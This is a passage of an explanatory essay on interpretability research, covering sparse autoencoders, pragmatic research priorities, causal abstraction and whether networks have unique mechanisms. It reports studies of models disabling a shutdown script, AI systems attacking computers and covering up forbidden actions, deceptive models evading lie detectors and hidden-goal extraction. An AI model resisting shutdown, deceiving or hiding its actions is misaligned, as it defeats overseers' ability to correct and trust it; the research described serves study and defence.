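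Practical tasks gave clearer answers. The Google DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would cope better with inputs unlike its training data, because it would be more likely to rely on the property it was meant to detect than on accidents of the training examples. Researchers can test this by comparing an ordinary linear probe with one that uses only a handful of an autoencoder's features. The team concluded that the prediction was largely false. The ordinary probe was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also noted. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, where the aim is to make a model lose particular knowledge. The one partial exception came from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that autoencoder features seemed better for detecting personal information, but not when the data was only in English.

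A likely reason for these failures is that researchers train a probe to detect the property they care about, whereas they train an autoencoder to reproduce activations in general. A probe that uses the autoencoder's features can't recover relevant information that the autoencoder left out. Autoencoders do leave out real information, since larger versions capture concepts that smaller ones miss.

The team published these findings in 2025, in a report that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists under a title beginning "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks". In the rest of the title, the team announces that it will give such research a lower priority. The team still saw some use for autoencoders but judged that they deserved less effort.

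They proved useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study why language models make things up, and came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew any facts about the person or thing in question. By changing these features, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know when asked something simple. The second effect would prove little by itself, since many ways of disrupting a model can produce it. It is better evidence here because the search for the features didn't depend on whether the model refused to answer.

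Sparse autoencoders also helped researchers find a planted goal, and researchers discovered that a model plans ahead by using a closely related tool. The team therefore recommends autoencoders for finding hypotheses, and training a probe on labelled examples when a researcher already knows what to detect. Work on autoencoders has continued elsewhere. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new variety.

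### Trying simple methods first

The team applies the same reasoning to its choice of methods. Its researchers start with the simplest ones, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and turn to complicated methods only when these fail. They learn more per hour from a fast method, and each added complication brings more settings to adjust and more chances for mistakes. They would gladly use a complex method that had already worked on an important task.

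They followed this rule when they studied models that resist being shut down. A model works through maths problems on a computer, asking for each new one, and then learns that asking again will lead to a shutdown before it has finished them all. It can disable the shutdown script, and some models do so even when the prompt asks them to allow the shutdown. This looks like a wish to keep running, so the team checked by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

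The purpose determined the target here. The researchers needed to know whether Gemini was trying to avoid being shut down, which is a question about an attributed mental state, and they answered it with evidence from behaviour. The perfect compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a weak goal of staying in operation might also obey a clear order. That possibility matters for predicting what the model will do in a conflict that the prompt doesn't cover, though not for deciding how to word an instruction. The explanation also may not apply to other models, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

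### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. For years the company's interpretability team pursued this aim mainly by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that these priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

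One reason is that the company needs to work out the causes of actual misbehaviour and explain them to the public. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Lindsey observes that investigating such cases often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to its decision. A list of the model's components would not directly show either. He also expects that looking inside models will become more necessary because they are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

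The team still studies models' internals and does basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. Full decomposition is no longer its main focus, but that doesn't mean its researchers have concluded it is impossible. The team's stated time horizon is also shorter than Google DeepMind's. Nanda and his colleagues want work to be useful within about ten years, though they particularly value results in the next two to five.

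### Usefulness and truth

We might try to justify this way of working by appealing to explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations of the same thing can all be correct. Suppose a network refuses someone a loan. It may have refused her and not her neighbour because her income is lower. It may refuse most people on her income because few of those in its training data repaid their loans. We could also explain the refusal by tracing the circuit that computed her score. These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Some pluralists also hold that we can't always combine such explanations into a single complete one without losing something that each conveys. An opponent would reply that the circuit, described in enough detail, is the real explanation and that the others are convenient summaries.

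The pragmatic view does not depend on who is right about this, because it is advice about which explanations to look for, and pluralism is a claim about which ones are true. A pluralist can accept that a model's attitudes explain its behaviour as truly as its circuits do, and still want researchers to concentrate on circuits because circuits are more useful for ruling out rare failures. Someone who thinks that only circuits are real can talk about a model's beliefs, as a fiction, whenever that gives quick predictions.

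A team at Google DeepMind describes networks in a way that fits either position. It suggests that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. The team is content to work with the clear structure and leave much of the rest unexplained.

Even if we accept pluralism, we need evidence to choose between conflicting explanations. Our purpose may lead us to ask why Gemini disabled the script, but it doesn't determine which answer is right. If Gemini did so only because its instructions conflicted, then it didn't do so in order to keep running. Practical success is evidence too, though it can mislead. A sailor can find a ship's position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject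 an explanation like this, because they require explanations to refer to things really present in the network. Someone who cares only about the result could use such an explanation until it stopped working.

### Can researchers plan a breakthrough?

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that this kind of planning steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before developing their theories. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let us know in advance if it had worked. He accepts that more practical research may reduce the risks from AI, but thinks this would involve luck. He also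 worries that some of it will drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

Nanda and his colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should pursue it, although they disagree about how large a part. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They also point out that it is hard to know which ideas deserve years of effort. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

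Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because we remember them for succeeding. To compare the two strategies, we would also need to count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. The other side has no such count either, and the team admits it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse engineering. Some of the discoveries it values, such as the Othello network's representation of the board, had no obvious practical use.

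Another commenter proposed exempting researchers from the rule about proxy tasks if they could explain why the problem makes a good proxy hard to find and why they expect to learn something anyway. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but was a demanding standard.

### When a proxy misleads

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the post appeared. He argues that understanding is useful where proxy tasks mislead. A method may succeed at such a task for a reason that won't hold in the cases we care about. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people without writing that it intends to.

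The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could fail to track the real goal, and to replace it when it does. One commenter discussed a method in which researchers write the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well for extracting secrets from current models, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter suggested teaching a current model about the trick and then trying it again. One of the post's authors agreed that this could answer a narrow question, but preferred to study problems that arise in real models without such preparation.

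Tests like this can only reveal weaknesses that somebody has thought of. Gao's objection is most persuasive for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. If we know why a method works, we can ask whether the same conditions will hold in a new system, even if we have no particular failure in mind. But researchers can be wrong about why a method works, and they need further tests to find out. So Gao has given a good reason to seek understanding, but not a reason to do without proxy tasks.

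### Control without understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also argues that interpretability researchers should take on a wider range of work. The team used to limit itself to explaining behaviour by looking at internals. It now also includes work that explains behaviour without looking at internals, and work that looks at internals for other purposes.

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
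|---|---|---|
| **Using internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering or monitoring a model through its activations |
| **Using only inputs and outputs** | Reading the chain of thought, testing prompts | Ordinary machine learning |

Some critics worry about the top right-hand cell. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that understanding a model and changing what it does are separate aims, and that work on changing models tends to displace work on understanding them. Looking inside a model takes extra effort. If researchers who do it must also outperform methods that don't, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned from it. The essay's example is a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Its users can't trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the tool may describe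 thoughts that the model never had.

Venhoff and Arcuschin designed their hybrid to test an explanation, so it shows that understanding can help with a task. Other tasks require less understanding. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all its training examples, without changing the examples. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. They needed to know what those directions stood for, but not how the model would have used them. Anthropic needed similarly partial knowledge to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested. Google DeepMind classes that project as work on internals but not as interpretability.

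If the practical purpose determines what interpretability should explain, sometimes no explanation will be needed, as when OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. A pragmatist can accept this, because they value explanation only for its practical use. But OpenAI still had to train its next model, and restoring the old one did not show which training changes to avoid.

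## How an explanation at one level can hold of another

Suppose three researchers explain why a travel assistant booked a train. The first has found the assistant picks the cheapest option in nearly every test. The second has traced the features that led to the word "train". The third thinks the assistant wants to save money and believes the train is cheapest. All three could be right, but they could also conflict, for example if the features respond only to the word "Rome" and carry no information about prices. To find out whether they conflict, we need to know what each explanation implies about the others.

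### One algorithm, many networks

Philosophers call a process or state multiply realisable if quite different underlying mechanisms can produce it, as gears and silicon can both carry out a cash register's steps. Similarly, two chess programs might both treat a pawn as defended, one because its network has learned to detect defended squares and the other because it has searched through the possible captures. If this counts as a belief, the two programs have the same belief but reach it by different algorithms.

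Researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on modular addition all learn the same solution, since their circuits differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of this confusion to comparisons that mix up levels of abstraction, and argues that the different circuits carry out a single abstract algorithm. If so, even with a full description of one circuit, we would still need the algorithm to explain what the networks have in common.

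A more detailed explanation can be worse than a less detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if many slightly different activations would all have led a network to the same answer, an explanation that lists the exact values wrongly suggests that they mattered. This helps to answer the objection that, in any one network, the circuit alone produces the behaviour.

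This defence works only when the extra detail makes no difference. If the bird pecks harder at crimson, we need the shade to explain how hard it pecks. So we have to find out by experiment whether a simpler explanation leaves out anything that matters.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a precise account of when a simple explanation holds of a complicated system. It treats both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values they can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network already has this form, with activations as the variables and rules that come from the weights. We can write an algorithm in the same form. To intervene on a causal model, we replace the rule for one variable with a fixed value of our choice, then compute everything that depends on it as usual.

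*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a procedure. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a small causal model, called the high-level model. They then assign each of its variables to the part of the network that is supposed to hold it. Finally, they make matching interventions on the high-level model and the network and compare the results.

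Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition that has to hold. Let *L* be the network and *H* the high-level model. We need a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the model, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, the following must be true:

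τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

We should get the same result whether we change the network *L* and translate the outcome into the simple model *H*, or translate the change and make it in *H*. *H* can leave out most of what is in *L*, as long as everything it includes responds correctly. The translation also has to be reasonably simple, because if it can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network counts as implementing any algorithm that solves its task.

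### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. A person would probably add the first two and then the third, so they propose a high-level model with an intermediate variable *S*:

*S* = *a* + *b*

output = *S* + *c*

The high-level model and the network both output 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3). A second input, called the source, could be (4, 5, 6), which gives *S* = 9 in the high-level model. If we replace *S* with this value in the calculation for the base input, *c* is still 3, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

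To do the same to the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations from the place where we think it holds *S*. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), paste in the copied activations, and let it finish. If our hypothesis is right, it outputs 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Because the pasted activations come from a real input, the network can produce them there, unlike arbitrary numbers.

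An output of 12 rules out two alternatives. If the network didn't use that location, the output would stay at 6, and if the location held the total of all three numbers, the output would be 15. But 12 doesn't show that the location holds *a* + *b*, rather than the sum of another pair. Each number in the source is three more than the matching number in the base, so replacing any two of them adds six. A source such as (4, 7, 9) would distinguish between the pairs.

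| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. Even if every pair gives the predicted output, the location might hold *a* and *b* separately, since swapping both has the same effect as swapping their sum. We can check this by trying to swap *a* alone. If that works, so that the source (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network has not yet added *a* and *b* at that point.

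### How often do the swaps agree?

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the outputs match for 700,000 of the pairs, the accuracy is 70%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and an approximate one below that. When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so those pairs only test whether the model and the network give the same output without intervention.

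We should compare the accuracy with that of swaps at a location the network ignores. In the addition example, such swaps would still agree whenever the two inputs have the same *a* + *b*, which happens for 6.7% of pairs. The figure could be much higher in a task with only a few possible answers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the answer.

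The researchers used the method on two networks that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One, BERT, got 88% of a hard test right, and the other, an older kind of network, got 46%. The hypothesis was that a network first works out how matching phrases are related, such as "every baker" and "no angry baker", and then combines the results. For almost every kind of phrase, this held exactly on a sizeable subset of 1,000 examples in BERT, but only on much smaller subsets in the older network. In BERT, probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps worked at only a few, so the network made little use of the information in many of the places where it was present.

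The variables in a high-level model often don't match separate sets of neurons. Suppose that one neuron holds *u* + *v* and another holds *u* − *v*. Neither holds *u* alone, but half their sum equals *u*, and to change *u* without changing *v* we have to change both neurons by the same amount. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to look for variables stored like this. A program adjusts a rotation of the activation space so that swaps along the new directions have the effects predicted by the high-level model as often as possible. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits later work with making the method practical for large language models.

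Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried it on a real version of the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added them. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. The change between these layers was gradual. Of the three possible partial sums, *a* + *b* fitted best, probably because the model has no access to *c* while it processes *b*. Even so, it fitted only partly. A hypothesis with a single variable for the total of all three numbers scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches the total.

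A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret, because the hypothesis might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting different hypotheses cover different inputs. For example, at a middle layer the model may already have added *a* and *b* for some inputs but not for others. In a second task, with 64 true-or-false expressions, single hypotheses accounted perfectly for at most half of the inputs, while one combination of hypotheses accounted for 88%. However, the researchers assigned inputs to hypotheses according to where the swaps had worked, so the higher figure doesn't explain why the model would treat those inputs differently.

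### Testing a belief or a goal

The same method could test whether a network has a particular belief or goal, at least in the sense of having a state that plays the right role. Geiger and colleagues discuss a state that represents two faces as having the same expression, but don't report an experiment on beliefs or goals. Suppose the travel assistant knows that the flight is always quicker. The hypothesis for such an experiment would then have one variable for the assistant's goal and one for its belief about prices.

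| Goal | Believed to be cheapest | Predicted booking |
|---|---|---|
| Save money | Train | Train |
| Save money | Flight | Flight |
| Save time | Train | Flight |
| Save time | Flight | Flight |

If the assistant wants to save money and has read that the train is cheapest, it should book the train. We then replace the state that supposedly encodes this belief with the one from another run, with the same goal, in which the flight was cheapest. The assistant should now book the flight, although its text still lists the train as cheaper. In a run where it wants to save time, copying in the belief that the train is cheapest should not change what it books. A state that only made the network more likely to output "train" or "flight" could pass the first test but would fail the second.

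We would test the goal in a similar way. Copying in the goal of saving time should change the booking when the assistant believes the train is cheapest, but not when it believes the flight is cheapest. These predictions are demanding because beliefs and goals affect behaviour only in combination. A belief should also affect more than one kind of behaviour, so after we swap the belief, the assistant should recommend the flight to someone else who wants to save money. The edited model that located the Eiffel Tower in Rome failed this kind of check because it did not name the tower when asked what is in Rome.

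False beliefs raise a further difficulty. Suppose our adding network is always right except that it treats 7 + 8 as 14. We might say that its state for *S* misrepresents the sum. But we could also define a variable that equals 14 in this case and *a* + *b* in every other. A model with that variable matches the network perfectly, so strictly the network implements that model, and under it the network makes no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons why we might still prefer the first description. The larger system around the network may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler descriptions may be more useful for prediction in general. In either case, we can attribute a false belief only if we accept a slightly less accurate description.

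### Does a network have levels?

Some researchers want to use levels to organise the whole field. For example, He and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to refer to Marr's three levels when they plan and discuss their studies, and they list methods from neuroscience for each level. The methods for the computational level include experiments on perception and on animals' natural behaviour. Those for the algorithmic level include ways to decode information from groups of neurons, and those for the implementational level include ways to measure what single neurons respond to.

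Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, also build on Marr, but they focus on how findings at one level can guide research at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood better what each part did only after someone proposed a series of steps for the circuits to carry out. Vilas and colleagues contrast this with research on a GPT model in which some middle layers seemed to carry factual information. Later work showed that finding where a fact is carried doesn't guarantee that editing there will change it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misjudged what those layers do because nobody had worked out step by step how the model recalls a fact.

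One criticism is that it is hard to say what belongs to which level in a trained network. Davies and Khakzar describe earlier work that applied Marr's levels to the training process instead of the finished network. In that scheme, the algorithm is the procedure that sets the weights, and the network's architecture is part of the implementation. So two researchers can both give an "algorithmic" explanation of the same network but describe different processes. The study of modular addition even places what it calls a universal abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level.

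A related problem is that the same procedure can count as an algorithm in one description and an implementation in another. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Adam, a popular training method, is one way to carry out gradient descent, and that Adam itself leaves details such as the learning rate unspecified. Vilas and colleagues add that the choice of how much detail to include is often arbitrary, and that neuroscientists rarely find one function for each part.

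We can use causal abstraction without deciding how many levels there are. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show this with bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours in the wrong order. Given (3, 2, 1), the first pass swaps 3 with 2 and then 3 with 1, leaving (2, 1, 3), and the second pass gives (1, 2, 3). We can describe every comparison, or only the list after each pass, or only the original and sorted lists. Each description is an abstraction of the one before. The last one gives the algorithm's behaviour, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a causal model with two variables, the input and the output. Marr's labels are convenient for indicating what a study is about, but we can't use them to show that two explanations are compatible.

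### When explanations conflict

Two explanations conflict if they predict different results from the same change. An account of the adding network in terms of *S* is compatible with a list of the activations that hold *S*, but it conflicts with the hypothesis that the network adds *b* and *c* first, even though both explanations predict the right answer to every sum.

A mechanism has to explain a system's behaviour, so any proposed mechanism that would produce the wrong outputs is false or incomplete. Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour can also help researchers find the mechanism, especially if they study unusual cases and how the system fails. For example, a network that adds long numbers digit by digit and sometimes fails to carry should be wrong by exactly 10 or 100, while one that estimates the answer should make errors of many sizes.

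A mechanism can rule out a mental state that would explain the behaviour. If the travel assistant always picks the cheapest option, it may be comparing prices, or it may have only learned to prefer trains because they were cheapest in every test. If swapping everything the network represents about prices leaves its bookings unchanged, then a belief that the train was cheapest didn't cause it to choose the train. Researchers have to be careful with such a result, since they may have missed a second place where the network stores the prices, or another component may have compensated for the change.

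Researchers can in turn use an attributed belief or goal to decide which variables to look for, as in the table for the travel assistant. Once they have found a variable, they can use it to predict untested behaviour. In one experiment that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, a language model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers. The currency doesn't affect the answer, but a model that had only seen dollars might still make mistakes with Turkish lira. Researchers who had located the variables in the model's comparison could use them to predict how it would do on variants like this, including some for which other prediction methods failed. Roughly, the model was right when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

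## Whether a network has one correct mechanism to find

The question of which algorithm a network runs may have no single answer, although we assume one when we ask it. For example, the exclusive-or function takes two inputs, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. We can compute it as "*A* or *B*, and not both", or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

| *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | Both | *A* without *B* | *B* without *A* | Output |
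|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate steps keep different information. The first has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those values don't show which input was 1. The second has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we look inside a network that computes exclusive-or, we might therefore hope to find out which algorithm it uses.

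### Trying every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether researchers' usual criteria would identify a single correct mechanism. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to try all its circuits.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that got every answer right. To interpret a circuit, they treated each neuron as a logic gate, such as "or", by choosing a cut-off to separate activations that count as 1 from those that count as 0. An interpretation was valid if every neuron's activations fitted its gate, given the gates assigned to the neurons before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8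 each.

Méloux and colleagues then started from the two algorithms in the table and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values, so that swapping activations between inputs always had the predicted effect. They found 159 ways to do this, with some for each algorithm.

The numbers are large partly because the cut-offs are flexible. In another of their networks, the activation of one neuron falls into three ranges, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003 the neuron computes "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.321 it computes "neither". Each choice requires a different explanation of what the later neurons do.

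The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because they count the same algorithm once for every set of neurons it fits. For the network with the three-range neuron, Méloux and colleagues also listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or and tested them all with swaps. Only four passed. All four combine "*A* or *B*" with "both", and none uses "*A* without *B*", so the swaps favoured one of our two algorithms in this network. But when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits in the same network, they found 114,230 interpretations.

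No network had only one interpretation, and the number grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but once they have found one, they can search for others that do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 for the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each, running alone, scored the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing a discovered circuit as *the* mechanism for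 a task.

This may go too far, because a circuit that can do the task alone isn't necessarily the one the whole model relies on. The search picks, from more than 30,000 connections, a set that solves the task when the rest are set to zero, so it could assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use as a unit. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit needs the few connections it shares with the first, or the other connections interfere with it.

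*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, from late 2026, tests every subset of a small group of neurons in pretrained models. It reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It also compares two ways to remove a neuron, setting its activation to zero and replacing it with an activation from another input. In one of its studies, the results of the two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons.

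The circuit that researchers find for a task can also depend on the size of the components they count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, vary little between examples of a task, but also vary little between tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

### When any algorithm fits any network

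The tests so far matched variables to particular neurons or connections. Causal abstraction also lets researchers translate activations into new coordinates with a map and make the swaps there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves the task.

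We can see why with a network that adds *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose it adds *a* and *b* first, but we want to show that it starts with *b* and *c*. If each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can compute all three numbers from them and set one of its coordinates to *b* + *c*. After we replace that coordinate with its value from another input, the map can compute the new total and produce activations that make the network output it. Every swap then gives the predicted result, but only because the map does the addition.

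The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be produced from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the first almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if an object runs a program whenever its physical states can be mapped to the program's states, then ordinary objects run all sorts of programs. A common reply was that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program requires. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of the argument, because the network also passes causal tests.

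Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in Pythia, a family of language models, using the task about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. They trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers to serve as the map. With it, the swaps gave the right result 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment shows that the problem also occurs in models the theorem doesn't cover.

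One way to block the result is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. With these, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in some other way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activations encodes a symbol and their size encodes its position. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored non-linearly in this way, so this restriction may miss little. However, researchers who only use linear maps are unlikely to find one. The dilemma in the paper's title is that we have to assume something about how a network stores information before we can test which algorithm it runs.

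Another way is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complicated map on names it hadn't been trained on, it did badly, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. This test doesn't require the network to store information linearly, but researchers have to decide which new inputs the map should handle.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can also make a network appear to use a variable it doesn't use. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, then add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

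Suppose we plot this neuron on a horizontal axis, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and a direction that does control the verb on a vertical axis, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about one man is at (−1, 0), and one about one woman is at (1, 0). Suppose also that our map's variable is the position along the diagonal halfway between the axes. If we give the first sentence the second one's position on this diagonal, it moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, as if the subject's gender controlled it.

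This can happen with hypotheses that researchers take seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and one plausible hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. A plain rotation didn't find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to. When the researchers plotted what the map had found, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had joined them diagonally. Removing both directions from the activations only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but the result is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on these directions to carry.

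### Clocks and pizzas

Even if each network had one mechanism, networks that do the same task might have different ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds numbers by adding angles on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports that networks with a similar structure tend to learn a different one, the pizza algorithm. The algorithm that a network learns changes sharply as researchers vary the network's width and the strength of its attention.

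The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. Modulo 5, for example, 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all give 2. One step around the circle is 72 degrees, and the midpoints lie at 72, 72 and 252 degrees, which are on one line because 72 and 252 are opposite directions. Their distances from the centre are 1, 0.31 and 0.81. The midpoint is a weaker signal when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas the clock's signal is equally strong for every pair. Researchers can use this difference to tell the algorithms apart.

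At a more abstract level, the difference may disappear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* looks at groups of neurons that share a wave. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four higher and four lower. Such a group can only narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, but other groups have different spacings, so together they leave one answer. Clock networks show the same pattern, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, where any number from 0 to 14 can be identified by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5.

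A single model can also use different mechanisms for what we would call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants, which differ in features such as sentence structure, across three language models. Circuits found on one variant often failed to explain what the model did on the other, and in some pairs the failure went both ways.

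### Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own features?

The question of uniqueness also arises for features. If a network computes with a definite set of features, we might expect a good method to find roughly the same set each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. The pattern held in three language models, though some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a subtitle stating that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

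Features can also look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. To check features in bulk, researchers often have a language model describe what activates a feature, then score how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), these scores do not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature can respond to a particular word even if the network does nothing useful with that information.

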